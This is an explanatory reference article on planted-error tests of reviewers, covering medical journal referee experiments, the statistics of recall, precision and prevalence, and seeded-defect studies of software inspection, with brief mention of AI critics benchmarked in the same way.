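# Planted errors as tests of human reviewers and AI critics

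## What is a planted-error test, and what does its score mean?

A planted-error test measures how well a reviewer finds mistakes. The tester puts a known mistake into a piece of work, gives the work to the reviewer, and checks whether the reviewer reports the mistake. The reviewer may be a referee (a human expert who reviews manuscripts for a journal or conference), a software inspector, or an airport officer who checks X-ray images of bags. Since 2022, it may also be an AI critic, a language model trained or prompted to point out faults in a piece of work. In the 1970s, software engineers planted bugs in programs to see how many their testers would catch. Planted-error tests are one kind of known-answer test, in which the tester already knows the correct verdict on each case.

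### Work without an answer key

A research paper has no answer key, so it is hard to tell how good a review of it is. Suppose a journal receives a manuscript about a 200-patient trial of a new blood-pressure drug, and the referee reports four problems. The editor would like to know whether the four are real and, which is harder, whether the referee missed any. The authors can't supply a list of mistakes, because they would have corrected any they knew of, and an editor who could find them all would not need a referee.

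Asking a second referee and comparing is of limited help, because referees disagree a lot. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Only this experiment and a smaller one in 2014 measure such disagreement directly. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate a disagreement rate of 20–25% at another conference, ICLR. This estimate is probably a little low, since the same method underestimated the measured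 NeurIPS rate when Huang assumed the usual four reviewers per paper.

Agreement between journal reviewers is also low on the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17. Some researchers dispute the measure. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that referees at one German journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection, and that a different version of kappa shows higher agreement in peer review generally.

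Accept-or-reject decisions reflect reviewers' taste as well as a paper's errors, so narrower questions are more useful here. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, referees of 107 manuscripts at least partly agreed only 52% of the time on whether the statistics were appropriate and well described, and 53% on whether the data supported the conclusions.

Some of this disagreement is honest difference of opinion. When the NeurIPS organisers showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews, in 48% of responses the chairs said that the paper had been borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. A grader wants to count such misses, but comparing two reports reveals one only if at least one referee caught the error. If both missed it, their agreement makes them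 look reliable.

### Making a key

The tester gets around this by adding errors to the work. In a copy of the drug manuscript, the tester changes "fell by 4 mmHg" in the abstract to "fell by 8 mmHg" while leaving the results table alone, deletes the sentence on how the trial assigned patients to the drug or the placebo, and makes eight more changes of this sort. Each of the ten is a planted error, a mistake put into a work on purpose so that the tester knows what the reviewer should find. The manuscript without these changes is the clean copy.

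"Clean" here means only that the tester has not changed the manuscript. It may still contain natural errors, which are those the authors made unintentionally, such as miscounting the patients who dropped out. A natural error would appear in both copies, but the answer key lists only the ten planted errors.

Researchers who test AI reviewers give similar reasons for planting errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors because real papers come with no ground truth on whether a comment is correct. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, rejected human reviews as the standard because their quality varies widely. Litvak altered ten psychology papers, partly by deletion. In one, he removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis requires, and in another, the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their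 main measure. Omitting a sentence is an error if the reader needs it to judge the claim.

Even for the part of the work it covers, the key can include only faults the tester can be certain of creating, such as a changed number or a reversed citation. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used only objective errors with a definite place in the text. They left out novelty and significance, which generally lack a clear ground truth but are a large part of what referees argue about.

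The answer key can also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous, and 2 not errors. A reviewer who rightly ignores a planted change that isn't an error loses a point. If two of the ten changes to the drug manuscript turned out not to be errors, a referee who caught all eight real errors would score 80%.

Finally, someone has to decide whether each comment matches a planted error. "The abstract seems too optimistic" might or might not count as finding the 8 mmHg. For thousands of comments, testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that compares each comment with the entry in the key.

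### Recall, and how far to trust it

Suppose the referee's report on the altered manuscript contains twelve complaints, and seven match planted errors. Recall is the share of the errors present that the reviewer reports, so recall on the planted errors is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Recall on all the errors in the manuscript is unknown, since nobody knows how many natural ones there are.

Ten errors is a small sample, so luck affects the score. For 7 out of 10, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the referee's true recall runs from about 35% to 93%. These are the limits because a referee with a true recall of about 35% would find seven or more errors with a probability of 2.5%, and one with a true recall of about 93% would find seven or fewer with the same probability. The referee might therefore miss most errors or almost none. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 60–79%.

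The calculation treats the ten errors as independent draws, each with the same chance of discovery, which is doubtful when they are all in one manuscript. A referee who skims the methods section will miss every error in it, and a referee who checks one table against the text will probably check every error in that table. Ten errors in one manuscript therefore provide less information than ten errors spread over ten manuscripts, and the correct interval is usually even wider than the calculated one. Zubeldia and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both compute their intervals by resampling whole papers, which keeps errors from the same paper together.

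### The other five complaints

The other five complaints match nothing in the key. Each may be a false alarm, meaning a reported error that is not an error, or a natural error, such as the miscounted drop-outs. Precision is the share of a reviewer's reported errors that are real. The referee's precision is 7 out of 12, or 58%, if all five complaints are wrong, and 100% if all five are right. The key does not show where in that range it falls. Nguyen and colleagues do not measure precision because, without an expert to check, they cannot tell whether a comment on an unaltered passage identifies a real fault that was already there or one the reviewer invented.

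The clean copy helps with this, up to a point. It has no planted errors, so each comment on it either points to a natural error or is a false alarm, and an expert can check which. Most of the work is in that check. Litvak did not do it, and wrote that the resulting benchmark made recall measurable but not precision.

Published false-alarm figures can count different things. In this reference, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer flags. Zubeldia and colleagues instead report the share of *flags* on clean copies that are clearly false. These rates can differ widely. If a reviewer raises 100 flags on 15 clean copies, and 10 flags are false, each on a different copy, then only 10% of the flags are false, but 10 of the 15 copies have received a false flag.

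### Why prevalence matters

An editor sorting through manuscripts wants to know whether each one has a serious error, rather than which of ten errors it contains, so the unit is now the whole manuscript. Prevalence is the share of items under review that contain an error. For example, a reviewer given 1,000 manuscripts might flag 80% of the flawed ones (the recall) and 10% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate).

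Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 manuscripts and flags 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. If half the manuscripts are flawed, the reviewer flags 400 flawed and 50 sound ones, so 89% of the flags are right. If only 2% are flawed, the reviewer flags 16 of the 20 flawed manuscripts and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only 14% of the flags are right. The reviewer's rates are the same in both cases, but the share of correct flags falls because sound manuscripts far outnumber flawed ones in the second.

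| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Flawed papers among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Doctors know the same formula from screening tests, where recall is called sensitivity, one minus the false-alarm rate is specificity, and precision is positive predictive value. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives it. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* shows the same drop with a medical test that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its positive results are correct 82% of the time when half the people tested have the condition, and 19% of the time when one in twenty has it.

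When errors are rare, precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. At 2% prevalence, a reviewer with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has 14% precision. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 62%. This is a problem for planted-error tests because recall is the rate they make easy to measure.

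A precision figure from such a test also needs care because the tester chooses the prevalence. A test made of equal numbers of altered and clean copies has a prevalence of at least 50%, and the 89% in the table's top row is partly a product of that choice. Nobody knows the right value for real manuscripts, and it depends on what counts as an error. Almost every manuscript has a typing mistake somewhere, but far fewer have an error that overturns the main result. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* covers the case where sensitivity and specificity are reliably known and only the prevalence is in doubt. The usual medical teaching, as in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, also treats sensitivity and specificity as stable when prevalence changes, while allowing that they may shift in practice.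 A shift is particularly likely with human reviewers because people may look less carefully for things they rarely find, which the report discusses again with airport screening.

### From the test to real work

The referee found 70% of the planted errors in the drug manuscript. To conclude that this referee finds about 70% of the errors in ordinary manuscripts, an editor has to assume three things: that planted errors are as easy to detect as natural ones, that the referee behaves as usual during the test, and that the planted errors cover the kinds that occur naturally. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the editor would still need these assumptions. The rest of this reference covers the evidence for and against them.

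Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. The 8 mmHg in the abstract is easier because it contradicts a table that the tester left alone, so a referee can catch it by comparing two numbers. An author who made a mistake in the data file would have carried it into the table, the abstract and the discussion, and everything would match. A tester can also make the test too hard by planting errors so subtle that few authors would make them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when a language model writes the errors for a test of other language models, the errors may lean towards mistakes that such models notice easily, which would inflate measured recall.

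The test itself can change how a reviewer behaves. A referee who suspects a test may read more slowly and complain about more things, which raises both recall and false alarms. The NeurIPS organisers did not tell their duplicate committees about the experiment, to avoid influencing how they worked. The altered manuscript may also reveal the test, since ten extra errors is a lot for one paper. Zubeldia and colleagues put only four into each copy to stay nearer to a typical paper, and still noted that a blatant error might draw attention away from a subtle one beside it.

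A test's coverage depends partly on the proportions in which it plants different kinds of error. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong numbers and 10% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each will measure a recall of 50%, but if four out of five natural errors are omissions, the reviewer's recall on real manuscripts is 26%. Litvak planted errors evenly across categories and calls the unknown mix of natural errors part of the benchmark's most important limitation. Weighting each category by how often it occurs in real papers would fix this, but someone would first have to count natural errors, including the ones that reviewers miss. Software engineers have tried to estimate how many real errors remain by using the share of planted errors found. A kind of error that the tester never planted gets no weight in the score, however common it is.

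## How many planted errors do journal referees find?

In the larger experiments, journal referees reported about a quarter to a third of the serious errors planted in a manuscript. When the errors were subtle and the manuscript was otherwise sound, they reported fewer than a fifth. All of these experiments come from medical journals, where editors and researchers began sending altered or invented manuscripts to referees around 1990. The scores include only the errors that referees wrote down, and referees may have noticed more.

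### Two experiments from 1998

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a report of a fictitious trial of the drug propranolol, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to 262 referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The referees missed two thirds of the major errors. According to Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011), in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the referees failed to notice that the trial's results did not support its conclusions. An editor would probably want a referee to catch that fault before any other, because most readers of a medical paper rely on its conclusion.

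In the same year Godlee, Gale and Martyn published an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They introduced eight weaknesses into a real paper and sent it to 420 referees to test whether referees do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Some referees saw the authors' names and others did not, and half of each group were asked to sign. A further group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing it was a test. On average the referees commented on about two of the eight weaknesses, and neither hiding the names nor asking for signatures changed this.

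Many referees never sent a report. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, counted 184 reports from the 360 referees in the four groups that knew of the study, and rated the experiment at high risk of bias for that reason. The referees who replied may have been more careful than the others, in which case two errors out of eight is an overestimate.

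### The BMJ training trial

The *BMJ* later ran a larger experiment to test whether a short course makes referees better. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, chose three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work. They picked topics such as medical records and communication so that any referee could follow them. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. Of the 1,256 referees they assessed, 609 were eligible and agreed to take part (a later paper on the trial gives 607). The referees knew the papers were part of a study and received the journal's standard guidance.

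All the referees reviewed the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a package of exercises by post, and a control group received nothing. Two to three months later, everyone who had finished the first review got the second paper, and about six months after that, those who had finished the second got the third. Two researchers read each review without knowing the referee's group and counted the major errors the referee had found. Their counts agreed closely.

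Before training, the referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives averages of 2.71 for the second paper and 3.0 for the third. Part of this small rise comes from referees leaving the trial, since those who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, while those who stayed had found 2.67. The average for those who stayed therefore rose only from 2.67 to 2.71 between the first and second papers, even though two thirds of them had been offered training in between.

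Scores also varied a lot between referees. If every referee had the same 29% chance of reporting each major error, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.4. The actual figure for the first paper was 1.9, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review. Some referees were clearly more thorough than others, or at least wrote more down.

The table shows the average number of major errors found by each group after the training.

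| Group | Second paper | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |

On the second paper, the referees with the package found on average one more major error than the control group, and those from the workshop found 0.83 more. On the third paper, the differences shrank to 0.66 and 0.47. After Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the referees' scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons, these differences were no longer statistically significant, and the team concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent.

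The trained referees' scores rose slightly from the second paper to the third, but the untrained referees' scores rose more, which narrowed the gap. The untrained referees may have learned from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier for them to spot. The trial can't separate these explanations, because every referee read the papers in the same order.

It is also uncertain whether the effect had disappeared. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, compared 418 trained and untrained referees from this trial in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, and its averages match those for the third paper. The trained referees found an average of 3.25 of the nine errors and the others 2.7. The difference of 0.55 errors per paper has a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.90, so by this calculation a small benefit remained. Cochrane has low confidence in the estimate, which rests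 on one trial that lost almost a third of its referees.

The referees had expected more, as 81% of the workshop participants who answered the question thought their reviews would improve, as did 82% of those who used the package. Two editors also rated every review on a scale from 1 to 5. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 0.29 higher than the control group, less than the 0.4 that Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

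Referees reported biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. In a randomised trial, chance should decide who gets which treatment. If doctors can influence the assignment, they may steer healthier patients into one group, and a difference in results is then weak evidence about the treatment. Referees of medical trials learn to look for this. They did worse on errors about the study's context, and in 2008 Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to assume that referees will detect most major errors, especially those about context.

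### The same errors with a different result

Emerson and colleagues (2010) planted errors to find out whether referees are biased in favour of positive results. They invented a trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint replacement or spine surgery. All the patients got a dose before surgery, and half also got antibiotics for 24 hours afterwards. In one version of the manuscript, one regimen worked better than the other, and in the second version neither clearly did. The two versions were otherwise identical, including the methods section and five planted errors. The team sent one version or the other to 238 referees at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned a review.

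Referees of the positive version found an average of 0.41 of the five errors, so at least 59% of them reported none. Referees of the no-difference version found 0.85. The first group also scored the methods section higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although it was word for word the same in both versions, and 97% of them recommended publication, against 80% of the second group. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the bias was larger at one journal, where 98% recommended the positive version and 71% the no-difference version. At the other journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could have been chance.

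The doubling in errors found has at least two possible explanations. Referees may read more critically when a result disappoints them. They may also complain more about everything, including sound passages, and so mention more planted errors. A count of false alarms would help tell these apart, but the published results cover only the planted errors.

An older Scandinavian experiment varied the language of the manuscript in the same way. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News that his team had sent referees one paper either in English or in their own language, with statistical and other minor errors planted in both versions. Referees who read the English version rated the paper as stronger and missed more of the errors. Riis called this a bias in favour of English, but statistics are also harder to check in a foreign language, which would also lead referees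 to miss more errors.

Authors' prestige has a similar effect on recommendations. Okike and colleagues (2016) invented a study of communication and safety in surgery and put five subtle errors in it. The Scientist's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* reports that 119 referees at an orthopaedic journal reviewed the manuscript. About half learned that the authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and the other half saw no names. Seeing the names raised the share of referees who recommended publication by about 20 percentage points. Both groups read a manuscript with the same errors, so their recommendations evidently depended on more than the errors.

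Comparisons like these depend less than a measurement of recall does on how closely the planted errors match natural ones in difficulty. If two groups read the same errors, a difference between the groups comes from whatever the tester varied, even if the errors are easier or harder to find than natural ones. The average of 0.41 out of five is much less informative on its own, since a tester who planted more obvious errors would have got a higher number.

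### Beginners and trainees

Two small studies used planted errors with people learning to review. Sixteen of the 25 participants in a peer-review workshop reviewed a trial report with eight planted errors. They found between zero and six, with a median of three. Fourteen of the sixteen noticed that the conclusion was wrong, half reported the flawed randomisation, and five reported a problem with masking (hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment).

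This is nearly the opposite of the result with the propranolol manuscript, where two thirds of experienced referees overlooked an unsupported conclusion. Sixteen people are too few to show that beginners are better at spotting wrong conclusions. The beginners also had specific instructions, and their manuscript's conclusion may have been more obviously wrong, since errors of this kind can be obvious or very well hidden.

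The other study used planted errors for teaching. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) gave 78 neurology residents (doctors in specialist training) five published papers to review over about a year. The team had planted ten errors in each paper by breaking the guidelines on what a research report must include. Half of the residents discussed their reviews with a mentor. The team tested the residents' knowledge and rated the quality of their reviews, but did not report how many errors the residents found.

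Knowledge scores fell from 66% to 55% over the year, and mentoring made no clear difference to the decline. Even so, the mentored residents felt they understood research methods better. Like the *BMJ* referees, they were more confident in the training than the measurements justified.

The next table turns the results into recall, to make the experiments easier to compare.

| Referees | Planted errors counted | Average found | Recall |
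|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 10 major | about a third | about 33% |
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 8 | about 2 | about 25% |
| *BMJ* training trial, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Orthopaedic journals, positive result | 5 subtle | 0.41 | 8% |
| Orthopaedic journals, no difference | 5 subtle | 0.85 | 17% |
| Workshop participants | 8 | 3 (median) | 38% |

These percentages depend heavily on which errors the testers planted. The orthopaedic referees were not necessarily four times worse than the *BMJ*'s, because their errors were subtle slips in a well-designed trial, while the *BMJ*'s referees were looking for major faults. Recall on natural flaws, which a later section covers, doesn't look much better. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised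 trials.

### Do referees stop after a fatal flaw?

A low score can also mean that the referee saw no point in continuing the review. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, made this objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She was replying to Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, who had written that he once sent a paper with eight planted errors to 300 referees and that none found more than five. Greenhalgh had been one of those referees and did not know then that the paper was a test. These details fit the 1998 experiment but not the training trial, whose referees all knew about the study.

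Greenhalgh told the journal that the paper was unpublishable and probably always would be. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to review it more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report for the authors, but they never asked. She thinks many referees did the same, and would "hole the paper below the waterline and return to their day job". Because she listed only three flaws, she could score at most 3 out of 8, or 38%, however many she had noticed.

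Referees can reasonably stop looking for errors in a bad paper once they have found enough to reject it. An editor needs only one good reason to reject a paper, and a complete list of faults is useful mainly to authors who will get a chance to revise. The more major errors a tester plants, the sooner a referee can stop, and nine major errors is a lot. Schroter and colleagues conceded that the *BMJ* would not usually send its referees papers this poor, and that some referees may have stopped early for this reason.

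They answered that this would have affected all three groups about equally. If so, the comparison between trained and untrained referees is still roughly valid. However, trained referees recommended rejection more often, so they may also have stopped early more often, which would make the training look less useful than it was. Even if the groups were affected equally, the figure of 2.58 out of nine, which people usually quote as the trial's main result, could still be too low.

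A better test is to look at the referees who did not recommend rejection. They had found no flaw they considered fatal, and anyone who asks for revisions has to say what needs revising. If stopping early explained the low scores, these referees should have found more errors than those who recommended rejection, but they found fewer. Over 60% of the referees who recommended rejection had reported the paper's biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others, and this was true of all three papers.

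On the first paper, 70% of the referees who went on to complete at least one more review recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who dropped out. So between 30% and 42% of referees let through a paper with nine major errors, or at least thought its authors could repair it. Greenhalgh's explanation doesn't apply to these referees.

However, the split doesn't settle what the average referee can find. Referees reject papers because they find errors, so those who found the fewest were bound to end up in the group that did not reject, which partly explains that group's low scores. Some of those who did reject may have noticed six errors and listed only three, and there would be no record of the other three. For most of the referees in the trial, the count is therefore a lower limit on what they noticed.

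The orthopaedic experiment avoids this problem, since 97% of the referees who read the positive version recommended publication and so had no fatal flaw to stop at. They still reported, on average, only 0.41 of the five errors. Some may have noticed a small slip and thought it too trivial to mention, but a referee who recommends publication is normally expected to list the corrections needed first. So a good part of the low recall in these experiments looks genuine, though early stopping probably lowers the scores of referees who have rejected a paper.

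A tester could directly measure the effect of stopping early by asking half of the referees for a recommendation and the other half for every fault they can find. The number of extra planted errors the second group reported would show how many go unreported under the usual instructions. Planting one major error in each manuscript instead of nine would also help, because a referee who stopped after finding it would still have found every planted error.

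Greenhalgh also complains, more broadly, that the *BMJ*'s staff treated peer review as a technical job of spotting errors when it is really a matter of interpretation and judgement. There is some evidence that error-spotting and judgement go together. At the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, editors rate each review on a five-point scale, and Lippert and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between the ratings a referee receives and the ability to detect deliberate errors in a test manuscript, so each accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other. Referees who find planted errors tend to write reviews that editors value, but editors are evidently also rating something else.

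### False alarms

None of the published figures for these experiments includes false alarms. The researchers in the *BMJ* training trial counted the planted errors that each review identified and ignored its other complaints, some of which may have been mistaken, so a referee who criticized every sentence would have scored very well.

The trial's clearest result was that 92% of the self-taught referees and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of the control group. Schroter and colleagues reasonably counted this as an improvement, because all three papers deserved rejection. But the training may have made the referees harsher as well as more perceptive, and a referee who rejected every paper would also get a perfect score on this measure. The trained referees did find more major errors in the second paper, so harshness is unlikely to be the full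 explanation.

Sending some of the referees the original published papers would have shown whether the training improved their judgement or just made them stricter. If trained and untrained referees had rejected the originals equally often, the training would have improved their judgement. If the trained referees had rejected more of the originals too, the training would have made them at least partly just stricter, and editors would turn away good papers as a result.

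### One referee or several

Referees were scored individually in these experiments, but an editor usually has two or three reports, which makes the figures less alarming for decisions to reject. In the control group, 76% of referees recommended rejecting the second paper. If an editor picked three of them at random and followed the majority, the paper would be rejected about 85% of the time. Editors don't simply count votes, though, and one referee's description of a biased randomisation may outweigh two favourable reports. The experiments stopped before an editor's decision, so it is unknown how often a flawed paper would have been published.

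Finding the errors is harder than rejecting the paper. On average, a referee reported 29% of the major errors in the first *BMJ* paper. If every error were equally easy to find, three random referees would together report about 64% of them, or 1 − (1 − 0.29)³. The true average would be lower because some errors were easier to find than others, so the three would mostly find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

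Suppose each referee has a 60% chance of reporting each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of reporting each of the other six. The average referee still reports about 29% of the nine errors. Three referees together would report 94% of the easy errors but only 34% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. The editor would need about ten referees to get beyond 80% overall. The *BMJ* trial collected hundreds of reviews of each paper, enough to calculate the real figure, but the published results are averages for single referees.

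Editors can do better than this by choosing referees with different strengths. In the two trials that Bruce and colleagues pooled, adding a statistical referee improved the final manuscript's quality by a little over half a standard deviation. Those trials used ordinary submissions without planted errors and measured how well the revised papers were written up, so they don't show how many more errors the statistician caught.

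## What have seeded defects shown about software inspection and code review?

Software engineers have tested their reviewers much as medical editors have, by planting errors, and the software reviewers have scored a little higher. In most of the experiments below, people who read programs and related documents found between a fifth and two thirds of the errors that the experimenters knew about. Software engineers call a planted error a seeded defect. Programs suit these tests because they normally come with a specification, a document stating what the program should do. A program that does something else has a defect, and this is less open to argument than a medical paper's conclusions.

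### Inspection and code review

Software inspection, which Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, is a planned reading of a program or document by a small group. Each reviewer usually reads the material alone, then the group meets to collect the defects, and the author repairs them. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), inspectors of one IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, while unit tests, which run small parts of a program separately, found 8. Inspection accounted for 82% of all defects found.

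The 82% counts only the defects that somebody found, so it may overstate recall. If the inspectors and testers had both missed another 20 defects per thousand lines, the inspectors' recall would have been 38 out of 66, or 58%, and nobody at IBM would have known.

Many companies now use a lighter process, usually called modern code review. One or more colleagues read a developer's proposed change to a program in a web tool that shows the old and new versions side by side, and they comment on it without having to hold a meeting.

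Seeding provides an answer key and also makes comparisons fairer. On a real project only a few people read each change, so a reviewer who finds more defects than a colleague may have been given code with more defects. An experimenter who gives fifty people the same defects can compare the people, or two ways of reading, and see which kinds of defect each way misses.

### Reading a program or running it

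*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal article 1987) evaluated three ways of finding defects. A code reader gets the program and its specification but can't run the program. The reader works out what each small piece does, combines the pieces to understand the whole program, and compares this with the specification. A functional tester can run the program but can't see its code, and chooses inputs using the specification. A structural tester sees the code, writes inputs that make the program execute every statement at least once, and only then receives the specification to check the output against.

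The subjects were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals who wrote satellite support software for NASA and a contractor. Everyone used all three methods, applying each to a different program. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and had 34 defects in total.

Only some of the defects in Basili and Selby's experiment were seeded. In two of the programs, the programmers had made all the defects during development, and for one of these, a database program, the experimenters used a record of the defects to put them back. The other two programs had a mixture of original and seeded defects. The test was therefore closer to real work than one with only invented defects, and the experimenters still had a complete enough list to score everyone in the same way.

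The table shows the average number of defects each group found per program. The groups tested slightly different sets of programs, so the figures are comparable across a row but not down a column.

| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |

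The professionals found the most defects by reading, although they were used to functional testing and the programs had no comments. They found 3.3 defects per hour by reading and about 1.8 with either kind of testing. Among the students, reading did about as well as functional testing in the first group, and there was no clear difference between the three methods in the second.

Across all the groups, people found half of the defects. The professionals were overconfident and thought they had found 75%. The *BMJ* referees were similarly overconfident, expecting their training to help more than it did.

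Because they had a list of the known defects, Basili and Selby could also compare the methods by type of defect. The next table shows this comparison for all 74 subjects. An interface defect is a wrong assumption in one part of a program about another part. A control defect sends the program down the wrong path for some input.

| Type of defect | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
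|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| Interface | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control | 43% | 67% | 49% |

Structural testers did badly on omissions because a test designed to execute every statement can't execute one that the programmer forgot to write. In 44% of their attempts, they found no omissions. Code readers found omissions about as often as other defects, 56% against 54%. They had a specification of what should be there, while a referee usually has to know this from experience.

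The breakdown by type is based on few defects, and some were closely related. Six of the 13 interface defects came from one small program for handling lists. Three of those six appeared when a list had exactly one element, so a reader who thought of this case could find all three at once.

Basili and Selby also measured separately how often testers exposed a defect and how often they reported the defects they had exposed. Unknown to the testers, the software saved every input they tried, so the experimenters could work out which defects had become visible in the output. The inputs exposed 68% of the defects, and the testers reported 70% of those. One program printed an error message containing the misspelling "word to long". About three quarters of its testers made the message appear and didn't report the misspelling. They may have overlooked it or thought it too trivial to mention, and the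 referees' scores in the previous section are uncertain for the same reason.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) repeated the comparison with students at several sites and found that two kinds of testing were equally effective and both better than code reading. Its structural testing was stricter, requiring inputs that sent the program down every branch. The effectiveness of code reading also varied a lot between programs. The evidence that code reading is better therefore comes mainly from the 32 professionals in the earlier study, and it may apply only to people with similar experience or to similar programs.

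### Checklists and scenarios

The most common aid for reviewers is a checklist. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, thought checklists were too general to help. Questions such as whether all the interfaces are clearly defined don't tell reviewers how to find the answer, and everyone on the team looks for the same things. Porter and his colleagues instead wrote scenarios, which are step-by-step procedures for finding one class of defect, and gave each member of a three-person team a different one. One reviewer looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

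The 48 reviewers were graduate students. They read two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and the other for a car's cruise control. Each reviewer had two hours to read alone, and then the team met and wrote a joint list of defects. Teams that had used scenarios in the first round had to use them again in the second, because the experimenters thought people who had learned the procedures couldn't go back to reading as they had before.

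Porter and colleagues did not seed any defects, although their experiment is often grouped with those that did. All the defects were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the experimenters adapted them. The experimenters made the answer key by reading the documents, and found 42 defects in one and 26 in the other. They may have missed some, so the scores below could be a little too high or too low, depending on how many of the missed defects the reviewers found.

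In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The table shows the average share of the known defects that a team reported in each experiment.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
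|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid beyond a list of defect types | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Scenarios ranked first in every column. Overall, they raised the teams' detection rate from 35% to 51% among the students and from 21% to 38% among the professionals. Reading with a checklist was no better than reading without one, and may have been worse among the professionals.

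In the student experiment, reviewers whose scenarios focused them on one class of defect were better at finding those defects and no worse at finding others.

The professionals did worse than the students on every comparison, but not necessarily because they were worse reviewers. The specifications were mostly in a formal notation that industry rarely used, and the students were taking a course in formal methods, while the professionals had two lectures. There were also only six professional teams, so each of their percentages is an average of two results. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

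Neither experiment measured false alarms. The reviewers' forms had a space for marking a reported defect as a false positive, but all four performance measures that Porter and Votta list concern real defects.

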